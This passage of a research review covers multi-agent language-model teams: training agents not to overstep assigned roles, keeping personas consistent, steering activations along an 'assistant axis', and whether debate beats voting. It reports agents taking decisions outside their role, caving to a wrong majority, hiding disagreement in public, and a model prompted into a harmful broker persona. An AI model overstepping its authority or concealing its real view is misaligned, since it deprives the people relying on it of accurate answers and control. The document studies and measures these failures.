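At the chosen rank of 16, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs about 131,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can merge the product of the trained matrices into the original weights after training, so the agent runs as fast as before.

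The table shows the share of 500 test cases with overstepping:

| Agents trained | Qwen, with the added term | Qwen, examples only | Llama, with the added term | Llama, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 46.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| CEO only | 40.6% | 41.0% | 0.65% | 0.9% |
| CPO only | 18.0% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| Both | 8.4% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The selected examples produced nearly all of the improvement. With both agents trained, the added term lowered Qwen's rate by another 2.2 points, or 11 cases, which could easily be chance. The term mainly raised the role clarity score, which it trains the model to increase and which reached 0.91 for Qwen.

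Which agent most needed training also depended on the model. Training the CEO alone almost eliminated overstepping with Llama but barely reduced it with Qwen, so a developer with the budget to train only one agent would have to test both.

### A large role gain and a small quality gain

Zhou and colleagues then gave the trained agents a different set of software requests. Their main result on this set, which they call a "task success rate", is the average of the three quality scores, not the share of tasks completed.

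| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping | 81.3% | 15.5% | 62.3% | 0% |
| Code free of placeholders | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.711 | 0.764 |
| Programs that compile | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.872 |
| Match with the requirements | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.322 | 0.394 |
| Average quality | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.617 | 0.676 |

If the whole quality gain came from cases where agents stopped overstepping, each of those cases improved by only about 0.02 with Qwen and 0.09 with Llama. Many oversteps may therefore be harmless. For example, a CPO who settles the product vision alone may choose the same one the CEO would have. The training also covered only the opening discussions of requirements, while untrained agents wrote and tested the code.

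Llama may have gained more because its training examples came from Qwen, so it could have learned Qwen's way of stating requirements as well as its role behaviour. Training Llama on an equal number of randomly chosen Qwen conversations would show how much of the gain depends on selecting for roles. The paper gives no margins of error for the quality scores.

The decision marker raises a more serious doubt, because it affects both which examples were selected and how overstepping was measured. Every training example contained a well-formed marker, so the agents may have learned a format as much as a role. They certainly learned the format, since Qwen's overstepping rate differed by about 21 points between the strict and loose rules for the marker before training and by only 0.6 afterwards.

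The agents may also have kept to their roles better, since Qwen's rate under the loose rule fell from 67.0% to 9.0%. But both rules depend on the marker, and neither tests whether the CPO made a decision that belonged to the CEO. People could check this by reading a sample of conversations without knowing which agents were trained. A control experiment could train agents on conversations that have the correct marker but in which an agent oversteps its role. If the measured rate fell as far, the format would explain the result.

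### Rewarding a consistent persona

Agents trained on selected examples learn to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own messages, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used this to train three kinds of simulated person:

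- **A chat partner** has a life story and a set of personal traits.
- **A student** has one of 27 preferred learning styles. In earlier work, teacher agents had easily persuaded simulated students to adopt a style that was easier to teach.
- **A patient** has a condition such as depression or impostor syndrome. Untrained models often "recover" after a few messages.

The researchers defined three measures of consistency, all based on the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the agent's messages that fit its persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share that don't contradict any of its earlier messages. The third measure checks the agent's answers to questions about its persona against the correct answers.

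They used the first measure as the reward. For persona $P$ and messages $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds that the message fits and 0 otherwise. Line-to-line consistency would have been a poor choice. For two untrained models, it rose in longer conversations even as their messages fitted the persona less well, perhaps because the out-of-character messages agreed with each other.

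A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate conversations generated by three small models. It then trained with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the model changes in each update. The model playing the conversation partner stayed the same throughout.

| Simulated person | Untrained 8B model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Untrained 70B model |
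|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.946 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 0.639 |

The paper's summary reports over 55% less inconsistency, but the reductions calculated from these scores are larger. The share of inconsistent messages fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The 55% figure may come from the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%.

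Reinforcement learning added almost nothing for the chat partner, because imitation had already solved the problem. Two of the three models the chat partner imitated were much more consistent than the untrained Llama. The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the patient, where neither imitation nor a much larger model helped. This fits the idea that assistant training makes agents drop their roles, because a despairing patient behaves very differently from a cheerful assistant. In conversations of 60 messages, the trained patient still scored 0.877, compared with 0.571 for the untrained one.

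The test reused ten existing personas, so it doesn't show whether the model could play a new patient equally well. Training for each kind of simulated person took two or three days of generating and scoring conversations, then about ten hours of reinforcement learning on three to five data-centre processors.

### What the judge rewarded

The same judge provided the rewards and the final scores, and it read each message without the rest of the conversation. A patient with impostor syndrome could therefore score perfectly by crediting luck in every message. The reward can also penalise justified changes, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. In one published conversation, Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings, eventually admits that he is afraid of "getting exposed". The judge marked this as inconsistent, although a therapist might consider it progress.

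Another problem is that the judge's one-word answers sometimes contradict its explanations in the published student conversations, and the scores match the answers. The judge was supposed to answer YES if a message contradicted the persona. In a conversation that scored 0.4, it explained that all five messages fit the persona but ended three of the explanations with YES. In another that scored 1.0, it explained that three messages contradicted the persona but ended none of those explanations with YES.

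If such errors were common, the trained student's 0.994 could partly reflect messages that happen to get a NO. The errors may be rare, since people agreed with the judge on 90% of student messages in a validation test. The published patient conversations don't have this problem.

None of the rewards measured voice, and training may even make voices less distinct. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* that ordinary fine-tuning averages out unusual traits, such as a climate activist's support for nuclear energy. Their method freezes the original weights and trains a separate representation of each persona, along with LoRA matrices. It raised Llama's accuracy in predicting real people's survey answers from 28.8% to 40.7%.

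Part of that gain may have little to do with personas, because the models could have switched to more popular stock answers. On politics, three different models all scored exactly 13.8% without the method, which suggests that they gave everyone the same answers.

### Finding the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant character in the activations of three open models. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with five different system prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that fitted each role, then did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the average of the $N$ role vectors:

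$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bar{h}_{k}$$

A reply's position on this axis shows how assistant-like the model's activations are during that reply. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were close to the assistant, while bohemians, ghosts and bards were far from it. A model may therefore find it easier to stay in role as a code reviewer than as a fictional character, because a reviewer that drifts back towards the assistant changes less.

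Steering a model, by adding or subtracting a multiple of $v$ as it writes, changes how fully it adopts a role. Without steering, a Qwen model told to be a debugger gave its name as Qwen. When steered away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it spoke of praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became mystical and poetic when steered far enough. Steering might strengthen an agent's role, but too much could give every agent the same theatrical voice.

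To keep a model near its assistant character, Lu and colleagues limit its movement along the axis. For each activation vector $h$, the program calculates

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, while one at 3 moves up to 5. The researchers call this "activation capping", although here it sets a minimum.

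With the best settings, the limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts assigned the model a harmful persona. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall. The researchers had used these same tests to choose the settings, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

### When the assigned role isn't an assistant

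This limit suits a chatbot that should remain an assistant, but it could make a model worse at playing a patient or a hotel guest. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. With the limit in place, Qwen accepted the role but refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A researcher simulating fraud would need a broker who goes along with such requests. A model playing a despairing patient under the same limit might start giving sensible advice, the kind of failure Abdulhai and colleagues trained their simulated patient to avoid.

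Lu and colleagues didn't test how the limit affects an agent's ability to keep an assigned role, and it is unclear how many roles it would affect. They set this lower limit at the 25th percentile of their sampled replies, which should leave three-quarters of those replies unchanged. They also report that this percentile is roughly the assistant's average position, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the assistant lies near one end of the range of roles.

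The broker conversation also suggests that an agent may turn its partner back into an assistant by repeatedly asking for explanations. Without the limit, questions about the broker's background kept Qwen away from the assistant persona, while requests for explanations moved it back. By the end, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests. Across the study's longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position.

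For agents with other roles, a developer could calculate a direction for each role and limit movement away from that direction instead. *Mind Your Own Role* already targets assigned roles, adjusting activations to prevent overstepping. Separate directions may also help keep voices distinct, since holding two agents on the same model to one assistant-like minimum could make them sound more alike. A trial could run the hotel negotiation with no limit, the assistant limit and a buyer-specific limit, then compare echoing, final prices and how easily a classifier tells the two agents apart.

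## When distinct roles help or hinder a correct group answer

Agents that stay different can catch each other's mistakes, but the team eventually has to settle on one answer. If agents give in too easily, the team can lose a correct answer that only one or two of them had, but discussion can't correct anyone if they never give in.

### Five agents, two of them right

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days from delivery. A customer ordered shoes on 1 March and received them on 5 March. Five agents have to work out the last day to return them. Two agents count from delivery and correctly answer 4 April. The other three count from the order date and answer 31 March.

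| Procedure | What happens | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate vote | 31 March wins by three votes to two | Wrong |
| Open discussion, then a vote | Agents read each other's answers and may switch either way | Right only if more agents switch to 4 April than away from it |
| Evidence check, then a vote | Each side quotes the rule it relies on, and the agents compare the quotations with the policy | Right, if the agents have the policy and read it correctly |

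Voting fails here because the three wrong agents made the same mistake. If each had made a different one, the correct answer, 4 April, would have won with two votes.

The result of an open discussion depends on which agents switch answers. Suppose two of five agents start with the right answer. If each wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and each right agent has a 40% chance of switching to a wrong one, the team would end up right about 23% of the time. If the right agents never switched, this would rise to 49%. But if firm roles also reduced the wrong agents' chance of switching to 5%, the team would be right only 14% of the time. A developer can't tell only the right agents to hold firm, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

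### Premature consensus in 3,211 failed debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran teams of three, five or seven agents on eight task sets, including medical and financial questions, ethical judgements and programming. The agents used open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. In the usual set-up, each agent first answered alone and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The agents then read one another's answers, ratings and explanations, and could revise their own answers, for up to five rounds in all. If they never agreed, a moderator chose the answer.

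Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. A language model summarised these debates and suggested labels, which the researchers organised into a list of failure types. On a sample of 200 debates, the automatic labels matched human ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.84 for the detailed types. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the debates, but this figure is not very informative, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

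On the six task sets without programming, premature consensus, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. The labelling method may have widened this gap, because the prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones hid the outcome and allowed the labelling model to report no errors. Hard questions could also cause both wrong answers and careless agreement.

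A smaller part of the study avoids both problems. It pairs 152 debates that reached the right answer with 152 that reached a wrong answer to the same questions, and the labelling model wasn't told which were which. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between the two groups. This gives little reason to think that premature consensus explains why some debates fail.

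It also makes the researchers' early-warning program, which tries to predict premature consensus one round ahead, less useful. About 60% of its warnings were correct, but a team that acted on them might interrupt nearly as many successful debates as failing ones. The researchers didn't test whether acting on a warning improved the answer.

New errors were most common in round two, when agents first read each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues see this as the point where individual mistakes can become group mistakes. But the pattern is partly due to the design, because agents couldn't conform in round one, before they had read each other's answers, and fewer debates reached the later rounds, while all of them reached round two.

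### Roles, supervisors and retrieval

To see what reduced failures, the researchers compared set-ups that differed in one respect on the same questions:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Giving agents retrieved evidence | Wrong answers fell from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions |
| Assigning explicit roles | No detectable effect |
| Adding a supervisor | Less switching back and forth between answers, but no fewer wrong answers |
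| Using seven agents instead of three | No significant reduction in wrong answers |

The ethical judgements provide a simple comparison of teams with and without roles. Teams with roles could include one agent that judged actions by duties and another that judged them by consequences. Accuracy averaged over four team compositions was 61.5% both with and without roles. On the financial questions, where both versions had tools, it was 46.7% with roles and 48.7% without.

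Roles seem to help much more on the two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but there they came with extra information. Some roles, such as the evidence reader, could see passages that helped answer the question. These are average accuracies over the same four team compositions:

| Task set | No roles, no passages | Roles, passages for some agents | No roles, passages available to agents |
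|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.5% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| MuSiQue | 15.3% | 40.5% | 51.0% |

A study that compared only the first two columns would greatly overestimate the value of roles. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn against confusing organisation with information in this way. The gap between the last two columns suggests that reserving evidence for certain roles can reduce accuracy, because the other agents have to rely on a second-hand account of it.

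Same-model teams' trouble correcting errors is weaker evidence than these comparisons. Same-model and mixed teams worked on different questions, so the researchers left that contrast out of their controlled analysis. They also mostly tested small and medium-sized models on question answering. Roles could matter more when agents have to divide up a long project or negotiate for different people.

### Correct answers that agents gave up

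Pitre and colleagues also counted how often a correct minority changed the team's answer. In a "rescue", the first majority was wrong, but an agent that was right from the start ended up on the winning side. In a "suppression", the team overrode such an agent and gave a wrong answer.

| Agents | Rescue | Suppression | Share rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
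| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

The last column shows rescues as a share of all rescues and suppressions. This share falls sharply with team size, perhaps because one correct agent in a team of seven faces more opposition than one in a team of three. The larger teams also included different models, so size may not be the only cause.

Rates of suppression depend heavily on the task and on how suppression is defined. The same study found it in 28.8% of debates on ethical judgements and 9.2% of those on general knowledge. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) found it in 2.6% to 6.4% of audits, depending on the set of medical questions.

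*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest loss was on exam questions, where a team with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The largest gain was also on exam questions, where the team with one agent of each kind improved by 5.6 percentage points.

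When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reliably reduce the harmful switches and sometimes increased them. Both versions of the prompt showed each agent the others' solutions and then asked for "an updated answer", which may itself encourage switching. The models tested are also old and small.

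Agents sometimes switch answers because of their peers' arguments, not just because they are outnumbered. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

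An agent that disagrees with all the others has some reason to reconsider. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter. A rule that always protected the minority answer would therefore protect a wrong answer most of the time.

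### Voting against discussion

If discussion moves agents in both directions, a team might do as well by voting at once. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a model on seven task sets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, voting beats debate only because of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this form of debate 76%. On the other six task sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Debate therefore gave no clear benefit for its extra computation. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found no advantage over voting for their teams of different models, and Becker and colleagues found that answers can get worse as a debate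 continues.

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which agents treat each other's answers as votes. Each agent has a weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$, and its probability of giving that answer is the weight divided by the total. After each round, it adds the number of agents $c^{(k)}$ that gave answer $k$:

$$\alpha^{(k)}_{t} = \alpha^{(k)}_{t-1} + c^{(k)}_{t}$$

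Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 4 for the right answer and 6 for a wrong one. Each has a 40% chance of being right, so on average two answers in the first round are right and three are wrong. The new weights are 6 and 9, and

$$\frac{4}{10} = \frac{6}{15} = 0.4$$

A particular debate may strengthen or weaken a belief, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The vote after a debate can still be less accurate than the first vote, because agents that have read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses this growing similarity to explain why accuracy often peaks in the early rounds.

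The model's agents count answers but never examine the reasons that discussion is supposed to add, so a quotation from the returns policy would have no more effect than a bare "4 April". *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theories make different assumptions about what agents learn from each other, so the disagreement is about how well agents judge arguments. The even split of persuasive reasoning in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* is closer to the first theory.

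### Ways to delay agreement

The simplest safeguard is to collect every agent's answer before any of them reads another's, as most of these experiments do. The team can then fall back on a vote, and the developer can see which questions most need checking. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, teams that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Much of this difference is probably because agents agree more often on easy questions, but a developer could still reserve discussion and evidence checks for questions on which the first answers differ.

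Agents may also need to see their own earlier answers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a small Qwen model switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. The two versions also differed in other ways, and the comparison was exploratory, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Another approach is to ask agents not to hide disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave each agent private clues that revealed the right answer only when the team combined them. They compared an agent's public answer with the one it gave in a separate call that promised nobody else would see it. Their theory uses three quantities:

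- $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it.
- $a$ is how often such an agent also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- $\gamma$ is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves in the other direction.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the share of agents that privately hold the right answer is multiplied in each round by

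$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

The minority with the right answer grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which requires $c$, the rate at which agents hide their disagreement, to be below $\gamma/(\gamma+a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the minority grows by 27% per round. If they hide it 80% of the time, it shrinks by 28% per round.

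Across nine models, instructions to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. Discussion helped less when the rate of hiding was further above the estimated limit. That pattern is partly built in, because $\gamma$ and the benefit of discussion both measure how often agents switch to right answers. A follow-up test that controlled the rate of hiding, $c$, directly is better evidence. The benefit almost disappeared when every agent that disagreed had to go along with the majority. When no agent could hide its disagreement, the benefit rose for only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

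Another option is to hide each agent's confidence ratings from the others. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that, in theory, sharing confidence helps if more confident agents are more often right. But the ratings that Pitre and colleagues collected are a poor guide to correctness. Average confidence rose by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in debates that ended wrong and by 5.5 points, to 93.1, in those that ended right. Agents that see such ratings may mistake growing agreement for growing evidence. A developer could test whether hiding the ratings helps by running the same debates with and without them.

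A team can also keep a minority report, with the losing side's answer and reasons, for whoever makes the final decision. A study by He and colleagues tested something similar. A small statistical program used 22 features of the debate log, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout and whether it introduced new arguments, to decide whether to overturn the vote. When overturning the vote made the result better or worse, it made it better about 81% of the time. A language model that read the log and made the decision did more harm than good.

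The program's gains on all six task sets are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose the threshold for overturning votes separately for each set, using the same predictions they then scored. A loss was unlikely because they could choose a threshold high enough to overturn almost nothing.

### Whether an assigned opponent adds information

Preserving disagreement can help a team keep a correct answer. Choi and colleagues estimated the benefit by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for an immediate vote. Real teams have no answer key, and when the researchers instead had agents keep answers that matched the majority, debate reached at most 76%, no better than the vote.

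The case against assigned roles is that an agent told to disagree will do so whether or not it has a reason. Suppose a team's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If an independent reviewer objects to 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, its objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 75%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

A designated opponent that objects to everything leaves the chance at 50%. It may also talk a right agent out of its answer.

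A sceptic looking for a fault in "31 March" might still notice that the policy counts from delivery. Roles can also bring out different knowledge, which may be why a team with doctor and psychologist roles scored 84.2% on medical questions after a debate and 82.4% with a vote. But the scores fit a test of 272 questions, in which case the difference is only five questions. On school mathematics, a team with personas did worse in every form of debate than with a vote. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that results vary substantially depending on which model gets which role, so an average effect near zero could hide some good assignments and some bad ones.

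A developer can make an assigned opponent more informative by giving it something to check. In the returns example, the developer could give the sceptic the policy and require it to quote a sentence that contradicts the majority. If the sceptic found none, it would report that and let the vote stand.
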